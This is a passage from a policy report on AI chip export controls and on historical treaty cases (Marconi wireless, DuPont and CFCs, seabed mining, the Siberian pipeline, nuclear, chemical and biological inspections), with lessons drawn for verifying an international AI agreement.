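Companies have also carried out a restriction almost immediately. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens by letter that they now needed licences to supply chip design software to China. Within about a week, Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and take no new orders, and suspended its financial forecast. China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's. In early July the department withdrew the requirement as part of a trade truce in which China was to ease its limits on rare earth exports, and the companies began to restore access.

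The companies did not have to work out which Chinese customers were honest, because the letters covered the whole country, and any sale after a letter arrived would have been an obvious violation. Cadence received its letter in May and agreed to plead guilty over the military university in July, so the same company can be quick to obey a simple order and bad at policing individual customers. The episode doesn't show how well a longer ban would have held, because six weeks gave customers little time to look for other sources.

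### The Korean plants in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. The October 2022 rules would have required a licence for each delivery of controlled American tools to these plants, but the Commerce Department exempted the two companies for a year. In October 2023 it gave them open-ended "validated end-user" status, which let them receive approved American goods without individual licences. The department in effect relied on the companies to monitor their own compliance, but required them to keep records, report to BIS and accept inspections.

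In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status on 31 December. It called the arrangement a loophole that put American companies at a disadvantage, but did not accuse either company of misusing the tools. It planned to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not expansion or better technology. It then gave both companies annual licences for 2026.

Samsung and SK Hynix have kept investing in their Chinese plants for NAND, the memory used for storage. In August, Wang reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (2026) that both were raising spending on these plants through 2027. By November, Washington was withholding approval for American tools that SK Hynix wanted in Dalian, according to Wang's *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (2026).

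SK Hynix could offer American investment in return. Its US subsidiary, Solidigm, planned a $45 billion chip complex in New York state and expected earnings from Dalian to help pay for it. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times citing Reuters, reports that in early December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the land. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee 2026) may be right over the longer term, but the administration let the investment go, at least for now, rather than approve the tools. As with ASML's expansion plans, structural power did not extend to export licences.

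### When do companies take enforcement seriously?

On one reading of this record, chokepoint firms are effective gatekeepers. TSMC acted on the November 2026 rule within a day. It also began checking customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders through subsidiaries in Europe and Japan. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Korean report that Samsung halted shipments to Baidu's chip unit and to ByteDance. TSMC had earlier dropped a Singapore-based customer, PowerAIR, after an internal investigation.

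TSMC seems to have kept following the foundry rule even when it had an excuse to stop. The worldwide licence requirement behind the rule first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing in May 2025, so a foundry could have argued that its own duties had lapsed. Moolenaar wrote that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the foundry rule. He also asked BIS whether it had found any diversion, so he can't have been certain.

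The other reading is that governments have given enforcement to companies that earn their money from the customers they are supposed to police. Applied and Cadence fit this description well, and ASML's 2023 shipments fit it partly, although ASML had licences. TechInsights, an outside firm, found TSMC's dies by buying a finished processor and taking it apart. Otherwise, TSMC might have gone on filling Sophgo's orders.

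Both readings are right some of the time, and the difference seems to depend largely on how much business a company would lose by refusing a customer. TSMC lost little by turning away a Chinese designer in 2026, when its most advanced lines were fully booked. Demand for its 7-nanometre process was weak in 2023, when Sophgo was ordering. Applied worried that it would lose SMIC's business. This is an inference from a handful of cases, but if it is correct, a foundry's checks could weaken in the next slump, when nobody is watching them closely.

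Fines alone have a poor record of changing behaviour. BIS's $300 million settlement with Seagate in April 2023 was a public warning against supplying Huawei, yet TSMC went on making dies for Sophgo into 2024. A fine mainly deters people who suspect that they are breaking the rules. TSMC changed its practices before it had paid anything, but it was facing a possible $1 billion penalty, a new rule and a threat to its reputation in Washington. These causes cannot be fully separated, but the rule probably mattered most for routine orders, because it specifies which evidence the foundry must collect and requires it to stop if it has none.

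The presumption also removes the advantage a company gets from not asking questions. Under an ordinary end-use control, a company breaks the rule if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. Deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge under American law, but prosecutors still have to prove it. The November 2026 rule uses this weaker knowledge test for data centres. It requires a licence for chips that the seller knows will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. Cloud companies have thus also become enforcers, but the rule contains no presumption about them, so it may repeat some of the problems the foundry rule was meant to solve.

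Governments have other ways to make companies check their customers more closely. BIS's "50% Affiliates Rule" would extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would force sellers to investigate who owns their customers. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027 under the trade truce with China, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). Taiwan is turning to criminal law, with five-year prison terms for illicit exports of AI servers, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. The threat of prison could deter the kind of sales manager who kept Cadence's customer secret, since employees do not pay their company's fines, but it is too early to know whether it will.

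Foundries' power over enforcement is different from a veto. TSMC never refused to apply a rule, but while the rule relied on its judgement, TSMC could weaken it by asking too few questions. BIS responded by leaving TSMC less to judge, first with the presumption and then by closing most of the ways Chinese designers could get round it. BIS could do this without TSMC's agreement, but the change was crude and also caught phone chips for Xiaomi and processors for Chinese carmakers, which have little to do with training AI models. Industry sources expect BIS to license the phone chips eventually, so officials will now have to examine one by one the orders that TSMC used to sort for them.

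## How did earlier international agreements deal with a dominant company that resisted?

BIS could bind TSMC with the November 2026 foundry rule because the United States needed no other government's agreement to issue it. A treaty needs many governments, so a company that loses at home may still find a state willing to hold out on its behalf. Italy did this for Guglielmo Marconi's wireless company. Negotiators also had to deal with DuPont over the ozone layer and with mining companies over the deep seabed. In 1982 the United States tried to control European companies without an international agreement, and their governments resisted.

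| Dispute | What the companies controlled | What they wanted | Who acted for them | How soon could others replace them? | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marconi, 1903–1911 | The leading network of coastal wireless stations | To refuse messages from rivals' equipment | Italy, and at first Britain | Rival sets were on sale; a rival network would have taken longer | British licensing power |
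| DuPont, 1974–1990 | About a quarter of world CFC capacity, and skill in making substitutes | No limits; from 1986, limits on every producer | United States | CFCs quickly; substitutes in about five years | Threat of US regulation, and a market for substitutes |
| Seabed mining, 1982–1994 | Mining technology | Secure claims without sharing technology | United States, Britain, West Germany | Nobody needed to, because mining did not pay | The treaty's need for rich members |
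| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | Turbines and compressors | To deliver their orders | France, Britain, West Germany, Italy | In part, within months | European defiance |

### Marconi and the duty to answer

In 1903 wireless telegraphy was used mainly to send Morse code between ships and the shore. Marconi's company, based in London, led the field and refused to exchange ordinary messages with ships that carried other makers' equipment, so a shipowner who wanted to reach its stations had to use its sets.

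The refusal became a diplomatic matter in 1902, when the German emperor's brother, Prince Henry, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German wireless equipment. Operators at a Marconi station near the Isle of Wight began to communicate with the ship, but refused to take a message once they found that it was using a rival's equipment. The emperor then called an international conference. Waterbury (1903), one of the American delegates, describes the incident in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*.

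Marconi's equipment was not hard to replace. Waterbury listed makers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany that already sold complete sets. The German government had encouraged two competing firms to form a joint subsidiary, Telefunken, in 1903. Government contracts supplied 70 to 80% of Telefunken's early revenue, according to *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (Tworek, 2016). German officials feared British control of communications and were willing to pay for an alternative. By 1906 the US Navy was using eight different systems. Rivals would have found it harder to copy Marconi's network, which included trained operators and stations on the British and Irish coasts, where Atlantic ships passed.

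The company had a legal reason for refusing as well as a commercial one. Its lawyers advised that exchanging messages with sets that infringed its patents would weaken its lawsuits against their makers. The British government's law officers, in an opinion held by the Public Record Office, agreed that this was a risk if the company did so voluntarily. But they thought that if a licence forced it to exchange messages, its patent claims would survive, provided it sued promptly.

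#### The Berlin conferences

Nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903. Germany proposed that coastal stations handle messages from any ship, whatever equipment it used, and every country except Britain and Italy agreed to recommend this to its government. The British delegates explained that their law let companies run wireless services to ships without government conditions, so Parliament would have to act first. According to the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), they also suggested letting a company charge more for messages from rival systems, since it had paid to build the stations.

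Italy went further, with Luigi Solari, a naval officer, proposing that every country temporarily adopt the single system with the best range and organisation. He said he had no fixed preference, but only Marconi's fitted the description. Balbi, in *Come Marconi influenzò la politica telegrafica italiana*, found that the company had been paying Solari since that year. Italy also had a contract to protect. Marconi let the government use his patents free in return for a promise to use only his equipment for commercial traffic for 14 years. Except in emergencies, Italy's commercial stations could not answer ships that used other equipment.

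Britain soon gained the power its delegates had lacked. From 1904 a wireless company needed a licence from the Post Office, which also controlled the lines that carried messages from the coast to London. In August that year Marconi's company agreed that if Britain joined a convention, the company would exchange messages with rivals and release the Admiralty and the insurance market Lloyd's from their contractual duty not to do so. In return it could charge extra for such messages for seven years and did not have to disclose the details of its apparatus.

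When 27 countries met in Berlin in 1906, Britain accepted the principle but was still bound by contracts with Marconi. The American ambassador's report, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), describes how the conference kept Britain in the agreement. The convention required coastal and ship stations to exchange messages whatever their equipment, but a final protocol let a government exempt some coastal stations if it opened others nearby to everyone. The delegates put the equivalent duty between ships, which Britain had promised to fight "tooth and nail", into a separate agreement that Britain did not have to sign.

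*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reprints the texts, which show how far the delegates went to keep one company's contracts from delaying the other countries. Twenty-one countries signed the agreement on messages between ships. Italy signed the convention with a reservation that it could not ratify until its contracts with Marconi expired or he agreed to change them, but the convention would still bind the countries that did ratify. Another clause allowed systems that could not communicate with others, but only if the technology itself prevented communication, not a device added to block rivals. The American limits that Nvidia designed its chips around had no such test of purpose.

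#### Britain gives way, then Italy

The company's supporters forced a debate in the House of Commons in July 1907. They argued that it had paid for its own network, which rivals would now be able to use. They also feared that a duty to communicate with every system would hold back better equipment that could not do so. Richard Haldane, the war secretary, answered that the company had agreed to the duty in 1904 because it needed a licence (Hansard, 1907). He added that the navy, the army, the Post Office and Lloyd's all supported the convention. The House rejected the motion against the convention.

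In 1909 the British Post Office paid £15,000 for all of the Marconi company's coastal stations for ships and the right to use its patents for 14 years (Hansard (1909)). It then opened the stations to ships using any wireless system. The price was 2% of the company's £750,000 capital, but the company kept its long-distance stations for traffic with America.

Italy took longer. In 1905 Marconi offered to cancel the whole contract, but the Italian ministry declined because it would have lost its free use of the patents. The company's managing director, Cuthbert Hall, wrote privately the next year that they had known the government could not accept. Marconi changed the contract only in 1911, after France and Germany put pressure on Italy, so that Italy could ratify the convention and attend the next conference in London.

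Marconi could keep Italy out for about five years, but he could not stop the convention, which was due to take effect in July 1908. Like the chip companies, his company depended on licences from its home government and had tied another government to its technology. But Marconi's rivals were already selling wireless sets, whereas nobody could soon replace TSMC. Noncompliance may also be harder to detect at a foundry, because an inspector might not notice incomplete records, while a ship's operator knew at once when a station refused to answer.

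### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Unlike Marconi's company, which had to be pushed, DuPont changed sides. The American chemical company was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, foams and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont then had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Other chemical companies could also make CFCs, so DuPont was never a chokepoint the way ASML is.

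DuPont at first argued that the science was too uncertain to justify limits on CFCs, although it promised to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. Consumer companies nonetheless dropped CFCs from their spray cans, and the US government then moved to end most aerosol uses, while European producers kept selling CFCs for aerosols. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market and were left with too many factories, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade.

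In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits on CFCs, and DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against them. The threat of regulation faded under President Ronald Reagan, and DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on that research in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Its scientists had found several substitutes, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available.

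British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. By the following year, EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut in CFC production. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began modeling rising production and found that it would deplete ozone in almost every case. In September DuPont announced it would support international limits. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a cut of about half by the end of the century. In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already falling over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

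#### What changed DuPont's position?

DuPont said it followed the science. One of its managers told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already made the commercial choice in 1986. Scientists still disagreed then about what caused the ozone hole, and the strongest evidence against chlorine came only after the protocol. But DuPont's own models were already a scientific reason to accept limits.

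A second explanation for DuPont's change of position in 1986 is that it wanted to sell substitutes. The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and only a few large companies had the engineering skill and capital to make them. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. But DuPont had known of possible substitutes since the 1970s and had put them aside, so their existence can't explain why it changed in 1986.

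The threat of regulation explains the timing better. DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted. The aerosol ban had already limited American producers alone. A treaty would bind their European competitors as well and allow a slower transition than the EPA wanted. Substitutes then gave DuPont a way to profit from a rule it expected anyway. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives together.

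#### Trade measures and the pace of the phase-out

The protocol also pressured countries that stayed out. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of its entry into force, and later had to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives these measures much of the credit for the treaty's nearly universal membership. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more trade.

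The negotiators also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 the members decided this was not feasible. The American foreign direct product rule takes a similar approach to chips and relies on companies to know how their goods were made.

Companies largely determined how fast governments could tighten their targets. Falkner points out that the negotiators never seriously considered having governments develop substitutes. They depended on companies to tell them what was possible, and the companies' product choices affected national positions. Britain's ICI moved quickly to chlorine-free chemicals, while DuPont also expanded production of substitutes that contained chlorine but damaged ozone less than CFCs did. European governments later pressed for earlier limits on these transitional chemicals than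 the United States did. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) stresses the protocol's expert panels, in which industry engineers found that users could give up CFCs faster than negotiators had assumed.

DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall profits that producers earned as CFCs became scarce, and it limited some of the substitutes.

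Like DuPont, American toolmakers that expect strict rules at home may want those rules to bind their foreign competitors too. But DuPont could replace CFCs with a more expensive product, while a treaty that capped computing power would shrink the market for chips. A treaty that only required better security features would be closer to the CFC case, because chip designers could sell new models to replace the old ones.

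### Seabed mining and the Law of the Sea

When the Montreal Protocol's members agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, developing countries wanted access to the substitutes. The industrial countries set up a fund to help them but rejected compulsory licensing of the technology. A similar demand had already helped keep the United States out of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

The dispute was about nodules, lumps of rock on the Pacific floor that contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. In the 1970s four consortia, including American, Canadian, European and Japanese companies, developed equipment to collect them, and some tested it at sea. They wanted secure rights to mine sites so that banks would lend to them. In 1980 Congress passed a law that let American companies apply for licences while negotiations on the convention continued.

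The convention's final text, which the conference adopted in April 1982, put the deep seabed under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. An applicant had to propose two sites of equal value and let the Authority reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The rules on technology in Annex III went further:

- If the Enterprise could not buy equivalent technology on the open market, a mining company had to supply its own on fair commercial terms.
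- If the technology belonged to another company, the miner had to get that company's written promise to supply it too. Without the promise, the miner could not use the technology.
- These duties would last until ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

The supplier rule is the closest precedent for a treaty that relies on chokepoint firms, because it applied to companies that had no contract with the Authority. An equipment maker could refuse, but it would then lose its customers on the international seabed.

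Reagan's administration objected to compulsory technology transfer, production limits, the Authority's voting rules and members' ability to amend the system later without American consent. The conference adopted the text by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. Britain and West Germany did not sign. The consortia had lobbied against the terms, but the administration's objections went well beyond theirs. It would probably have refused to sign even without their lobbying, so the companies had an ally in the government more than a veto of their own.

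Metal prices stayed too low to make seabed mining profitable, and most of the consortia lost interest. By late 1993 the convention had enough ratifications to take effect, almost all from developing countries. It was set to do so without the rich countries that would have to pay for the Authority and whose companies had the technology. The UN had been holding informal talks on changes since 1990, and in July 1994 its members adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed rules. The compulsory transfer provisions no longer applied. The Enterprise would have to obtain technology on the open market or through joint ventures, and the Authority could only ask companies and their governments to help. The agreement also dropped the production limits and gave the largest economy a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council.

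These changes met most of the American objections, and nearly all the other industrial countries joined. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never voted on joining the convention. The 1980 law therefore remained available to companies that did not want to wait for the Authority.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, took that route in 2025. Its subsidiaries held exploration contracts with the Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but the Authority had not finished its rules for commercial mining. In April Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits, and days later the company's American subsidiary applied for one under the 1980 law. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no state could authorise mining there on its own. In January 2026 the US agency in charge let applicants seek exploration and mining rights in one procedure, and the company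 filed again under the new rules.

Chip companies would have a similar interest in keeping their technology secret, and a treaty that required them to share it could give the United States or Taiwan a reason to stay out. A company can also use one state's law to avoid an international body, as The Metals Company has shown. Delay mattered little on the seabed because nobody was mining there, but chipmakers would keep producing during a twelve-year dispute, and the chips they sold could defeat the purpose of the treaty.

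### The Siberian pipeline

The United States stayed outside an agreement in the seabed dispute, and in 1982 it tried to impose its own rules on its allies' companies without any agreement. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and European banks and manufacturers were helping to finance and equip it. Its compressor stations needed large gas turbines, which companies in Britain, West Germany and Italy were building around rotors from the American company General Electric.

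After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made such equipment under American licences. The extension covered contracts the companies had already signed, so European companies faced American penalties if they delivered and Soviet claims for damages if they did not.

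The companies' governments made the decision for them. Britain used a 1980 law on protecting trade to forbid several companies, including John Brown, a turbine maker in Scotland, to obey the American rules. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a company based in Dallas, to deliver compressors that its parent had told it to hold back. The first compressors left Le Havre by ship in August. West Germany and Italy also told their companies to honour their contracts.

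A Dutch court reached the same result without a government order. Sensor, a Dutch company with an American parent, had refused to deliver seismic equipment bound for the Soviet Union, and its customer sued. In September the district court in The Hague held that the United States had no right under international law to apply its ban to Sensor, and ordered the company to deliver.

Washington responded by cutting several of the European companies off from American oil and gas equipment and technology. The sanctions hurt those companies, but they also hurt American suppliers and turned a dispute about the Soviet Union into one among allies. Even Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest European ally, objected publicly. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions, citing an agreement with the allies to study common limits on strategic trade. France denied that it had agreed to anything in return.

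The companies had little power of their own in this dispute. The American rule made it risky for them to deliver, while orders from European governments made it risky to refuse. The rule failed because several governments backed the companies at the same time, when Washington still valued those governments' cooperation more than the delay the rule could cause. Technology also mattered, because a French company, Alsthom, had a licence to make the General Electric rotors, and the Soviet Union could use smaller turbines of its own.

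The 1982 rule was a precursor to the foreign direct product rule, and the MATCH Act would again subject European companies to conflicting demands from two governments. But Dutch ministers have never ordered ASML to ship a machine that Washington wanted to block. Europe also had a second source of turbine rotors in 1982, while ASML has no second source for its American light sources.

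## What happened when inspection relied on, or exposed, companies' own technology?

Mining companies objected to the seabed rules partly because they might have had to hand over their technology. Inspectors ask for much less, but they may see trade secrets inside a plant, and they sometimes need equipment or records that only the inspected company can supply. An AI treaty would probably raise both problems, at TSMC's factories and in Nvidia's chips. Uranium, chemical and drug companies all worried about exposing their secrets. Reliance on companies was the issue when tobacco companies offered governments the industry's own tracking system, and when the US government needed electronics companies to build police access into their products.

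### Uranium centrifuges

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and bombs need about 90%. Centrifuge plants raise this share by spinning uranium gas in long chains of machines called cascades. An operator who reconnected the pipes could make bomb material in a plant built for reactor fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian uranium to weapons, therefore wanted to look inside the cascade halls.

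The owners had good reasons to keep people out, because rival companies and governments that wanted nuclear weapons could learn from the centrifuges. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor in the early 1970s and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

The argument became serious at the enrichment plant in Almelo, the Netherlands, owned by Urenco, a British, West German and Dutch company. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant and were refused. They could still work outside the halls, but from there they could not assure anyone that the plant was enriching uranium only to the level Urenco declared.

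Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found that disagreements, particularly over access, delayed a common approach to safeguards for more than a decade. In November 1980 the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, which all had centrifuge technology, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, the home countries of Urenco, struggled to agree with each other. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors over Almelo.

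The project finished its work in early 1983. Its main conclusion, according to Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, was that the best solution was "limited-frequency unannounced access" to the cascade halls. Inspectors would get in within two hours of asking. According to Laughter's *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs—2009*, the parties thought this was long enough for the operator to protect its secrets but too short to remove all evidence of illicit production.

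#### What inspectors could see

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes the visits, which typically take place four to fourteen times a year. Inspectors look for hidden equipment that could feed gas into the cascades or draw it off, and follow the pipes to see whether anyone has reconnected them. They compare the hall with reference photographs, which are kept at the plant in a container sealed jointly by the IAEA and the national authorities. They also wipe surfaces to collect particles that a laboratory can test for highly enriched uranium.

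Inspectors can check the gas by holding a gamma-ray detector against the pipes. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project chose a "go/no-go" test for this, which gives a pass or a fail, so inspectors don't need to learn exactly how the operator runs the plant.

The inspectors do not examine the centrifuges' rotors, bearings or casings. The IAEA's criteria provide for gas samples from the halls, but Durst and colleagues write that inspectors seldom take them.

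#### What they gave up

The participants agreed that production of highly enriched uranium was the greater danger and designed the visits to find it. *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009) describes the gap this left. An operator could bring in undeclared uranium, enrich it to reactor grade and ship it to a secret plant, and nothing in the cascade hall would look wrong. The secret plant could be small, because enriching reactor-grade uranium to 90% takes only about a third of the work of enriching natural uranium to that level.

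The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium within a year. Boyer and colleagues calculated that weighing and sampling errors at a typical large new plant were big enough that an operator could take about 140 kilograms from the enriched product with only a 50 percent chance of detection.

Chips are easier to count than gas, but inspectors could miss working chips at a foundry too, because some of the dies on every wafer don't work. Suppose a foundry starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large AI dies, and 70% of the dies work. It makes 420,000 good dies a month. If it reported that only 68.5% worked, it could keep 9,000 of them undeclared each month, nearly enough to fill one of the data centres that satellites may miss. Inspectors would have to count the scrapped dies as well as the good ones.

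The IAEA later tried to narrow the gap in its own inspections with a "mailbox" system. The operator files declarations about its uranium electronically, and inspectors arrive at random times to check them against the uranium on site, so the operator must commit to its figures before it knows when inspectors will come. A trial at Urenco's German plant in Gronau showed that this could work, and a foundry could file its wafer counts in the same way.

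The Hexapartite project met its own goals. The IAEA was still using the project's basic approach in 2009 and had extended it to plants in other countries. This suggests that inspectors of chip factories should check inputs, outputs and the arrangement of equipment, and leave the manufacturing process alone. An advanced wafer takes about three months to make, so a two-hour delay in admitting inspectors would rarely let a foundry hide a whole production run.

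The approach fits data centres less well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) proposes that inspectors visit them to count chips and look for tampering, and two hours' notice would do little to undermine those checks. But an operator could stop a forbidden training run and delete the files well within that time. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* makes the underlying point that computations, unlike uranium, leave no physical traces.

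### The chemical industry and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted in 1992 and in force since April 1997, had to cover far more companies than there were centrifuge owners. It bans chemical weapons and requires civilian chemical companies to declare some of their production and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a statement from the ratification debate, estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 American companies.

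According to the same statement, the Chemical Manufacturers Association had supported the treaty for more than a decade. Its 193 members had over 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals. Industry experts also helped develop the inspection methods, which governments tested before they settled the rules. For example, a United Nations list of negotiating papers from 1992 includes Spain's report on a trial challenge inspection, a type of inspection that follows an accusation.

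The trials mattered because they turned a general fear about secrets into specific problems that negotiators could solve. The convention's answer is "managed access". During a challenge inspection, the inspected country may:

- take sensitive papers out of offices
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers
- limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain the treaty's listed chemicals or their breakdown products
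- have inspectors choose some of the buildings at random instead of entering them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site.

A country that uses these measures must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it hides is unrelated to any violation. A separate confidentiality annex sets rules for classifying what inspectors learn and requires them to keep it secret, and a commission handles disputes over leaks. The OPCW's chemical analysers can also run in a mode that reports only matches with the OPCW's list of relevant chemicals, much like the go/no-go test on uranium pipes.

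#### Why the companies helped

The chemical industry's reputation had suffered because Western companies had sold Iraq materials and equipment that it used to make chemical weapons in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress, devoted part of its 1993 study of the Chemical Weapons Convention to the industry's changing attitudes.

Companies also stood to lose business if their country stayed out of the convention, which bans trade in some chemicals with non-members. The American association estimated that up to $600 million a year in exports was at risk. As with the Montreal Protocol, joining protected the companies' sales. They gave up little in return because none of them sold chemical weapons. This made it easier for the industry to offer what ICCA, the international association of chemical manufacturers, later described as "full and unconditional"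 support.

At the Senate's April 1997 hearing on the treaty, recorded in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the chemical association's president testified for ratification, but the head of the United States Business and Industrial Council and the owner of a Californian manufacturing company opposed it. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. Both limits go beyond what the treaty allows, and Congress added them after the chemical industry had accepted the inspection rules.

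The OPCW has inspected thousands of industrial sites since 1997. Its strongest tool is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory. No member has ever demanded one, even though OPCW investigators blamed Syria for several chemical attacks after it joined in 2013. Uppsala University (2026), which proposes an AI inspectorate with industry participation like the OPCW's, notes that governments do not invoke such inspections when a great power backs the violator. Under its proposal, unusual patterns in computing would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation.

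### The drug companies and the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspection system. In the mid-1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add one, and *Senate Executive Report 104-33* records that the Clinton administration hoped to draw on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proposed protocol's three main elements were yearly declarations by facilities that could make biological weapons, investigations after an accusation, and visits that did not require an accusation.

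PhRMA, the association of American drug companies, opposed the visits. Along with other life-science groups, it doubted that visits would catch anyone. Seachrist reports a letter in which the groups asked for only extensive declarations and challenge inspections. The companies also feared losing trade secrets, because a drug company's most valuable asset may be a strain of microbe that an inspector could pick up on a swab.

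On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. According to USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he told the other delegations that it would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business information at risk. The Arms Control Association quoted an official close to the talks as saying that no other country had refused to support the protocol. The negotiations then collapsed.

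#### How much did the industries' positions matter?

Drug companies were willing to accept international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization supported. They objected to visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because they thought inspectors could learn a lot about a company and prove almost nothing. This complicates the conclusion that industry decided both outcomes, with chemical companies securing one treaty and drug companies blocking the other.

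They were largely right on the second point. A military stock of nerve agent takes many tonnes of ingredients, some of which have few other uses. Nerve agents also leave recognisable traces, and British scientists identified breakdown products of sarin in soil from a Kurdish village four years after an Iraqi attack. A biological weapon, by contrast, can be grown from a small sample in the same kind of tanks used to make vaccines. Finding the microbe may prove little, because it may occur naturally or belong in a defence laboratory.

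Iraq shows the limits of inspecting sites. After the 1991 war, United Nations inspectors had unusually wide powers there, and they visited the plant that had made most of the country's anthrax, but Iraq presented it as an animal feed factory. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme only in July 1995, after inspectors found that it could not account for tonnes of imported growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. The evidence that exposed the programme came largely from purchases. This is encouraging for chips, because the sales records of TSMC and the memory makers would provide the same kind of evidence.

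The difference in detection can't fully explain the rejection, because the biology was the same for every government at the talks. Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug companies, and they were prepared to accept the text. The United States rejected even the declarations and investigations that American companies had asked for. The American government also had secret work of its own that the protocol might have exposed. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a small germ factory and a copy of a Soviet biological bomb to study the threat.

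The United States may have rejected the protocol because George W. Bush was elected. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol, according to the Arms Control Association. Both had an interest in defending the administration they served. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*.

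Most likely, the biology made a strong protocol very hard to write, the drug companies' opposition weakened American support for visits, and the Bush administration rejected what was left, partly to protect its own secrets. Some of the companies' scientists later tried to follow the chemical industry's example. In 2004 CSIS published plans for trial inspections of biological sites that more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers had helped design, but by then there was no negotiation to use them in.

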